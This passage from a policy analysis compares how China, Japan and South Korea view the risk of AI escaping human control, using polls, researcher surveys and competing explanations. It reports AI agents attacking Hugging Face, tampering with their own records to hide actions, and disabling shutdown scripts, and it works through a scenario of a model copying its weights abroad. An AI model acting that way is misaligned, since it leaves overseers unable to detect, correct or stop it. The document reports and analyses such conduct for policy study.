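Slightly more evidence exists for Japan than for China or South Korea. In June 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed about 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan but not the other two. About a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists job losses and loss of human control over advanced AI among the fears involved. These results combine all 15 countries, so they don't show how many Japanese people fear losing control of AI.

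A Japanese survey by Tanibe (谷辺, 2026), *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, covered more familiar risks. It found relatively weak concern about developers using people's data to train AI, though concern varied with the type of data. People who pictured AI as deciding by rules were more concerned about unforeseen risks. They may have been thinking of situations the rules do not cover, which is a different worry from misalignment.

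The lack of direct questions makes it hard to test Ichikawa's claim that the Japanese public does not share the West's anxiety about AGI. Japan's low average concern about risks is consistent with the claim, but the respondents were not asked about AGI and were thinking about cyberattacks, jobs and privacy.

American polls offer examples of direct questions about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes what the institute believed was the first large US survey devoted to AGI and superintelligence. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

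Exactly 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and about 2% thought it likely and named AI. So only about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) treated AI as a priority, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. If Japanese or South Korean voters answered the same way, politicians could ignore the subject without losing many votes, even if many voters accepted the argument. Without a similar poll in either country, this is only a possibility.

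### How far the figures can be compared

The Chinese respondents in the study by Gillespie and colleagues were much better educated than the general population, and 76% had a university degree. They were also more urban, and only 10% were over 65, compared with an expected 17%.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 75% of graduates and 50% of everyone else think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In a sample with 76% graduates, the result is:

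0.76 × 75% + 0.24 × 50% = 69%

If only 20% of the country's adults are graduates, the true national figure is:

0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 50% = 55%

The survey would then show the reported 69% for China, even though little more than half of the population agreed. Income can have an even larger effect. Across the 47 countries, 69% of people with high incomes considered existing AI rules sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes.

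When Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, the pattern of differences between countries remained, so China's lead over Japan is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The adjustment cannot fully make up for the missing views of villagers or of people who would never join an online panel.

Some of the difference between countries may also come from how people answer surveys. If Japanese respondents tend to avoid agreeing with strong statements, Japan will look both unexcited and calm about AI. One way to correct for this is to subtract the percentage who are nervous from the percentage who are excited in each country. In Ipsos's 2026 results, excitement exceeded nervousness by 16 points in India (79 − 63) and by 3 points in Singapore (61 − 58). If Indians had been 15 points less likely to agree with each statement, the figures would have been 64% and 48%, and the difference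 would still be 16 points. This method can't correct for every habit, since people who prefer the middle of a scale will have smaller differences.

The number of answer options also matters. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents in the Stanford AI Index see AI as more beneficial than harmful. Gillespie and colleagues got 69% from a similar question, but also let people answer that benefits and risks were balanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 separately and may not have published them, which makes the Stanford figure harder to check.

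Political caution is a particular problem for surveys in China. Censors have removed online posts about crashes involving automated driving, and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Caution is most likely to distort answers about whether current laws and safeguards are adequate, because answering no means criticising the state. People have less reason to hide their views on questions about personal use or excitement.

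The student survey shows how hard such caution is to measure. The researchers promised anonymity, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. When a reader in an online discussion of the survey wondered how much this had influenced the answers, one of the researchers replied that the students they met had seemed relaxed and mostly amused, because personal surveys are so unusual in China. That is mildly reassuring, but worried students might have chosen not to take part.

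Translation also makes it harder to compare countries. In English, "concerned" can mean worried or just interested. A Chinese translator could choose 担忧 (*danyou*), to worry, or 关注 (*guanzhu*), to pay attention. A Japanese translator could choose 懸念 (*kenen*), a misgiving, or 不安 (*fuan*), a more emotional word for anxiety. More people will probably say they pay attention to AI than say they are anxious about it, so a careless translation could move a country several places in a ranking. Comparing a country with its own earlier results is safer if the pollster keeps the same wording.

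Rankings make each country look more uniform than it is. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey in 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and operations performed by robots. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with the cars and the operations. But differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country.

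Variation here means variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how much people differ. If differences between countries account for 6% of the variance, a typical country's average is about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average (√0.06 ≈ 0.24). Two neighbors in Seoul will therefore often disagree more than the average Korean and the average American do.

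### What AI researchers expect

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which has run several since 2016. All the results below are from before 2025, so they don't reflect the most recent advances in AI.

In its third survey, in 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half of the researchers who responded put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so the typical respondent thought such an outcome unlikely but not negligible. The question combined two outcomes, and a researcher could have thought extinction very unlikely but a permanent loss of power more plausible.

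AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research. He declined after reading the questions because many of them seemed to take the existential-risk perspective for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the published answers overstate the field's concern. The answers could instead understate it if researchers who found the subject alarming preferred not to give a numerical estimate, but bias from objections like Dietterich's is more plausible.

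In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening by about 2046, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance by 2090. By 2023 the forecast for all respondents had moved to 2047, close to what the Asian group had predicted in 2016.

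That difference is about when researchers expect human-level AI, not how dangerous they think it will be, since a researcher can expect it soon and also expect it to be safe. The category "Asia" also doesn't distinguish China from Japan or South Korea. Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese scientists have signed warnings, but these can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

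## Why the reactions differ: the explanations compared

Public opinion cannot explain much of the difference between China, Japan and South Korea, because pollsters have rarely asked people there about losing control of AI. Analysts have suggested other causes: a country's place in the AI race, distrust of American companies, confidence in a strong state, culture, the standing of the people giving the warnings, and the incidents of 2026. Most of these analysts were trying to explain China, so Japan and South Korea are useful tests of their explanations.

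An explanation is needed both for whether each government accepts the danger and for why none of the three endorsed the slowdown, and a cause may account for only one of these. Since 2024, China's governance framework has described AI taking control from people. South Korea's government named the danger in August 2026 and Japan's prime minister did so in November, but South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's Basic Plan leave it out.

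### Countries that are behind

A slowdown lengthens the time a trailing country needs to reach the leader's present level. If its developers are eight months behind and everyone works at half speed, they need sixteen months to get there, and until then the country has to buy its best models from abroad or do without. That matters a great deal to a government that regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability", a phrase The News International quotes from the analyst Lian Jye Su.

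A trailing country may also worry less about alignment. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and borrow the solutions later.

If this explanation is right, we should expect a country to refuse to slow down while it is behind and to take more interest in safety as it catches up. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes such a change in a DigiChina forum. Lu writes that when Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu says, officials pay more attention to their safety, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address what worries others. Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026)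 also connects China's progress with its wish to set the rules for AI.

The timing partly supports Lu's explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with the Shanghai conference of July 2026. In the same forum as Lu, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi's speech at the conference contained his first known reference to *shikong*, loss of control, as a risk of AI specifically. But TC260 had written about AI seizing control in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind.

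A bigger problem for the prediction about slowing down is that the leader refused too. Xi visited Washington in late September, and Channing Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the two governments agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. A leader can fear losing its lead as much as a follower fears never catching up, so rivalry explains both refusals better than being behind does.

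South Korea fits this explanation more closely. The Korea Herald's editors opposed restraint there because they feared dependency, though they accepted that the danger was real. Naver dropped loss of control from its safety framework in July 2026, and about six weeks later the government included that risk in the national ethics principles, although South Korea's place in the AI race had barely changed. Being behind affects what a country is willing to do about the danger more than whether it believes the danger exists.

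The explanation also depends on which AI race one means. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a shortage of resources and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. One of those priorities is adoption, and Lee writes that Beijing's "AI+" initiative aims for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A limit on training the largest models would leave much of that plan unaffected.

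Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, offers a subtler version of this explanation. Qian finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging gradually, from robots that learn in the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. China is short of chips but has a strong supply chain for robots, while the United States has more chips and a weaker robot supply chain, so each side may be predicting the future that suits its resources. Someone who expects slow progress through robots has less reason to fear an intelligence explosion. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model suggests that not all Chinese developers think this way.

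### Warnings from people with something to gain

American executives who warn about AI also sell it, and some of them want to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators first work inside AI companies, then governments regulate, then democracies coordinate, and only then do those democracies seek agreements with China (Carr, 2026, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*). An official in Beijing could reasonably read this as an invitation to accept rules that others had already written.

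Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the American chip export controls of October 2022 to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This connection makes it easy to understand the suspicion that the warnings were a pretext for the controls, though it doesn't show that they were.

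The state broadcaster's commentary channel, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), expressed the suspicion two weeks before Amodei's essay. ChinaTalk, which translated parts of the piece, considers the channel an authoritative guide to Beijing's views. The channel saw at Anthropic a mixture of belief in AGI and belief in American democracy, which it called an "American disease". It complained that if an American company defines what is unsafe, its competitors will always count as unsafe, and asked for a scientific definition that both countries could accept. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the channel also warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

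Zhang adds that many Chinese analysts find it hard to believe Americans mean what they say. Analysts in Beijing look for motives in balance sheets and opinion polls, and often miss sincere conviction. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee Amodei's reasoning that AI will bring enormous power, that democracies should have that power, and that they should therefore restrict China's access to chips. The attendee was baffled that this was the whole explanation. Chinese engineers, who used to think they shared a project with their American colleagues, have reacted angrily. Commenters on Liu Shengyu's post about the arms race dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism.

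Distrust of Americans is not the whole explanation, because Chinese media do not generally reject American warnings. On September 10, 2026, 观察者网, a Shanghai news site known for its nationalism, published a long and respectful account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) relays his view that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning it. The article concludes that people may well be losing their understanding and control of AI.

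A month earlier, the finance site Sina had published 余华莘's column *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), which used the work of two Oxford institutes, one of them Matheny's, to explain existential risk. 余华莘 accepts that an AI able to improve itself could set off an intelligence explosion, and says that safety measures lag badly behind.

Two articles are a small sample, but they are consistent with how the Global Times treated the Anthropic researchers' warning and Amodei's essay. Chinese outlets report American fears about AI fairly readily but object when an American adds a demand. Distrust therefore explains much of Beijing's answer to Amodei, but it explains little about whether Chinese readers or officials believe AI could escape control.

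In South Korea, people can doubt a company's motives and still accept its warnings about AI. A Korea Herald editorial mentioned Anthropic's commercial interest in regulation but also called the safety problem real. American export restrictions strengthened the case for Korean models, but because of concerns about supply rather than distrust of the warnings. In Japan, an American book on extinction persuaded at least one reader, Mizutani, to take the subject seriously, but that doesn't show whether Japanese officials discount warnings from American companies.

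### Pulling the plug

Some people in China think the state could stop a runaway system by force. In a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing might respond by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Reuters also reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

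This deserves to be taken seriously because a model runs on particular machines, which need electricity and a network. A government that can order a data centre or a telephone company to switch off within minutes is better able to stop a model than one that must first find a law allowing it to do so. A national blackout might even keep out a system that had escaped in another country.

It is a much weaker answer to a system that has already copied itself abroad. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The whole model takes up 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10⁹ bits a second, copying it takes

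8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

which is about two hours and 13 minutes. A connection ten times as fast would need 13 minutes. The authorities would have to notice the escape, understand it and cut the right cable within that time. After that, shutting down every computer in China would leave the foreign copy running.

An AI copy that escaped abroad would still need powerful hardware, and a foreign company might notice that someone was using its chips. The escape wouldn't necessarily end control, but control would then depend on that company and its government. This is an argument for cooperation and against relying on one strong state.

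A model can also spread without escaping. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and people around the world have already downloaded them. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, the Chinese government could not recall the copies.

Detection is also difficult. ChinaTalk reports METR's finding that at least a fifth of the agents in the July break-in showed interest in tampering with their own records to hide what they had done. A government cannot shut down something it hasn't noticed, and officials who only suspected a problem would hesitate to order a blackout that would also stop hospitals and payments.

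The comparison between countries also counts against this explanation, which implies that officials will worry less about loss of control where the state has more power over companies. The Chinese state has the most power of the three, but its standards committee, TC260, has written the most about AI escaping control. Japan's AI Promotion Act gives officials no express power to issue orders, yet neither version of the Basic Plan mentions loss of control. TC260 apparently doesn't think being able to switch AI off is enough either, since it recorded models that disabled their shutdown scripts and asked for early warning and technical monitoring.

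Confidence in the state probably affects what officials attend to first. Lee describes the Chinese debate as one between control and speed, where control means the party's command of information, data and social order. Companies learn the same priorities, because they could lose their business over politically sensitive output much sooner than over a catastrophe. When Xi calls for "human control", Lee asks whose control he means. An official who mainly fears losing political control may well feel confident about AI without having an answer to the argument about misaligned systems.

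### Nature, robots and faith in progress

Some explanations are cultural. According to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times printed above Kuo's report, Chinese culture treats AI as part of nature, in contrast with the apocalyptic stories of the West. A similar claim about Japan is that people raised on comics about friendly robots will not fear intelligent machines. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk instead applied the idea to the West, telling Thompson that Western developers' views come from the science fiction they read when they were young.

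Researchers have tested the claim that Japanese people view robots positively, with mixed results. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots (*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, 2007). The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, a robot dog, so they did not represent their countries, though this should have made enthusiasm in Japan easier to find.

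*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared academics at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese academics had much more experience with robots. In a test of automatic associations, which measures how quickly people pair one idea with another, both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans.

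Some evidence points the other way. In the survey by Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robot surgery, though nationality explained little of the variation between individuals. Accepting a robot surgeon also means trusting a machine that does what the hospital intends, while the argument about catastrophic risk concerns machines that don't do what their operators intend.

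China's change of language is even harder to explain by culture. In September 2024, TC260 mentioned one future danger at the end of a list. By September 2026, it was warning in its preface that AI is already accelerating its own development. A culture formed over centuries did not change in those two years. Culture might explain why Chinese officials began from a calmer position than some Americans, but something else must have moved them. A defender of the cultural explanation could answer that culture affects how fast people respond to new evidence, but would then need to say in advance whether it will speed them up or slow them down.

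Cultures also contain more than one story. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes a ceramic mural that Beijing installed in an underground station in the 1980s, which includes the myth of the archer Hou Yi. When ten suns rise at once and scorch the earth, Hou Yi saves it by shooting down nine of them. Anyone who wanted an old Chinese story about restraining a dangerous power could use this one.

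Bequelin's own explanation is recent history. After the Cultural Revolution, when political campaigns had closed schools and persecuted scientists, Deng Xiaoping made science and technology central to China's recovery. By Bequelin's figures, the economy grew roughly a hundredfold over the next four decades, and output per person nearly fiftyfold. Most people could see the results in their housing, hospitals and trains, so they have good reason to expect new technology to improve their lives. This explanation fits the high Chinese optimism in surveys. Unlike an ancient view of nature, such an expectation can change within a generation. The history explains enthusiasm for AI better than it explains any particular view about misalignment, because people can welcome a new technology and still want safeguards on it.

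### Scientists at home, and the comparison with climate change

A warning may have more influence when it comes from someone the government already trusts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have all spoken about AI's deadly potential and help lead China's AI safety association. Logogram adds that Chinese experts made most of these statements in Chinese, often to live audiences, with no publicity abroad. They were therefore trying to persuade their own colleagues, not mainly foreigners.

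The best evidence for this explanation is the phrase "under human control", which went from Xue's committee to Xi's speeches. The timing supports it less well, because Gao Wen and his co-authors published their warning in 2021 and official language became specific only several years later. Respected scientists may be necessary, but they were evidently not enough. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a World Internet Conference at which experts discussed frontier risks while the official accounts of the opening session barely mentioned AI. Lee thinks Chinese researchers who work on such risks have far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

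Foreigners have also been able to present arguments in China about losing control of AI. In April 2026 three American researchers spent six days doing so in Shanghai and Beijing. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a philosophical argument that drew on Confucian and Western ideas, a technical argument about layered monitoring, and a method from intelligence work for spotting early signs of danger. The researchers left convinced that there was a basis for dialogue. That is their own assessment, and people who attend such forums are probably more open to the subject than most officials. Still, the visit shows that foreign campaigners and Chinese scientists can both make the case in China.

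Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, offers a precedent. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues that Beijing will act on AI safety when it sees a domestic priority there and not a foreign demand, as happened with climate change. The story has several steps:

1. In the 1980s and 1990s China was short of energy. Peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and blackouts were common.
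2. China joined the international climate panel at its founding in 1988 but resisted binding limits, because rich countries had caused most of the emissions. Some Chinese commentators called the whole subject a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.
3. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what a warmer climate would do to China. Their report, published in 2006, found that it already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply.
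4. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and prominent climate denial died away, perhaps with help from the censors.

This closely resembles the quarrel over Amodei's essay. Beijing again sees countries that are ahead asking it to hold back, and some Chinese commentators again suspect a plot. President Hu Jintao gave his speech asking rich countries to cut emissions first in 2007, a year after the domestic report. By then China had officially recognised the danger but still refused to carry what it saw as other countries' share of the burden. A government can likewise believe AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, so we can infer little about its beliefs from that refusal.

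According to Chan, the decisive message came from government agencies, which reported findings about Chinese farms and rivers. Famous scientists played a smaller part. If that is right, the case for AI safety in China needs an official assessment of what a loss-of-control incident would do to Chinese power grids, banks and hospitals. The 2025 national emergency plan was a step in that direction, since it listed AI *anquan* incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

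The comparison with climate change fails in several places, starting with speed. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, points out that some AI risks may move much faster than climate change, which leaves less time to learn. If China repeated its four-year study for AI, and the time for which agents can work alone kept doubling every seven months, that time would double 48 ÷ 7 ≈ 6.9 times during the study and grow by a factor of about 116. Agents that could work alone for an hour when the study began would have been replaced by ones that could work for almost five days when it ended, so the findings would describe systems no longer in use.

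The benefits and drawbacks of acting on climate change and on AI risk also differ. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so solar panels and electric cars made it more secure and gave it a leading export industry. Chan argues that China's climate policy goes beyond self-interest, because China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. Even so, China gained a lot from acting on climate. Testing and monitoring AI may earn some money, but delaying the best models would mostly be a disadvantage.

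Finally, partial effort works better against climate change than against AI risk. Each tonne of carbon a country doesn't emit reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. But if one developer's model escapes and cannot be stopped, all the other developers' caution may not help.

This explanation is largely untested for Japan and South Korea. In Seoul, former science minister Choi Ki-young raised the risk of losing control of AI, but only after the government had already named it. Both governments first accepted the argument in the ministers' statement of May 2024, which they negotiated with other countries, so a foreign route did win the argument at least formal acceptance.

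### Seeing it happen

The remaining explanation is that people believe AI can misbehave once they have seen it do so. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit each new incident into a story they already believe about approaching AGI, whereas China's leaders look at the evidence without a conclusion in mind. If he is right, evidence should persuade China's leaders more than argument would.

Samm Sacks (2026), in a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic, observes that China often writes rules in response to incidents, because the party needs to show that it listens to the public. When Baidu put driverless taxis on the streets of Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers got the leadership's attention. Sacks writes that the new governance framework was meant to deal with recent incidents such as agents resisting shutdown.

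The texts fit this account well in one respect. TC260 presented a theoretical scenario in 2024, but in 2026 it described things that models had done. The background material for South Korea's ethics principles also appears to refer to the July break-in. OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research released Chinese versions of their reports on the break-in, so Chinese readers did not have to rely on American newspapers.

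But the July break-in came too late to explain how the concern began. Xi spoke in Shanghai on July 17, four days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Arcesati notes that Xi had already raised loss of control in January, when he discussed future technologies with the Politburo. Experiments on deceptive models, which Zeng Yi cited that same month, may have contributed to the concern. The break-in made the danger concrete for people who already had some reason to take it seriously.

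Commentators also drew different lessons from the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, reported that nobody had told the agents to attack and asked how to stop agents from amplifying risks by working together. According to ChinaTalk, the cybersecurity outlet Anquan Neican concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at defence, and state-led channels on Weibo promoted a hashtag about Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese model. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted experts who concluded that technology should be open and that blocking it cannot solve global risks. In the United States, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) also included the Chinese model in its account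 of the incident.

The patriotic version overstated what happened. ChinaTalk finds that Hugging Face used Zhipu's model mostly to investigate the attack afterwards. It cites Dwarkesh Patel, who read both reports closely and saw no evidence that open models had provided much defence during the attack.

Chinese security specialists drew more useful conclusions. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence, because a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once. He wanted firm limits on computing, permissions and network access, with a circuit breaker that trips at the first abnormal behaviour. Huang Wenhong, of a research institute under the industry ministry, proposed treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Both proposals restrict the AI system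 itself, so both men took up the argument about loss of control, at least for today's systems.

Sacks's examples suggest one more test. If Chinese regulators respond mainly to incidents at home, a break-in involving two American companies should affect them less than one in Shanghai would. So far that has been the case. The break-in changed what officials and standards experts write, but the binding rules still deal mostly with content, consumer harm and similar problems that people in China have experienced. ChinaTalk similarly argues that the Chinese government expects the threat but does not yet consider it very urgent.

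### The explanations country by country

In the table, "fits" means the evidence agrees with the explanation's prediction, "fails" means it does not, and "untested" means the evidence discussed here does not settle the matter. Several explanations fit one part of a country's reaction but fail on another.

| Explanation | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind in the race | Fits the refusal to slow down; only partly fits the growing concern, which began while China was further behind | Untested | Fits the editorial advice against slowing down; fails on acceptance of the danger |
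| Distrust of the messenger | Fits the reply to Amodei; fails on other American warnings, which Chinese media relayed with respect | Untested | Fails, because editors noted the commercial motive and accepted the danger anyway |
| Confidence in the state | Fails, because a powerful state has written the most about loss of control | Fails, because officials have few powers and their plans leave the danger out | Untested |
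| Culture | Fails to explain the rapid change of language; recent faith in progress fits the public's optimism | Fails in two studies of attitudes to robots; untested on loss of control | Untested |
| Respected scientists at home | Fits the path of "under human control"; fails to explain why the change took years | Untested | Untested |
| Incidents | Fits the detail in the 2026 framework; the July break-in came too late to explain the first warnings | Untested, though the prime minister spoke after the break-in | Fits the ethics principles; fails on Mythos, which the government treated as a reason to build its own model |
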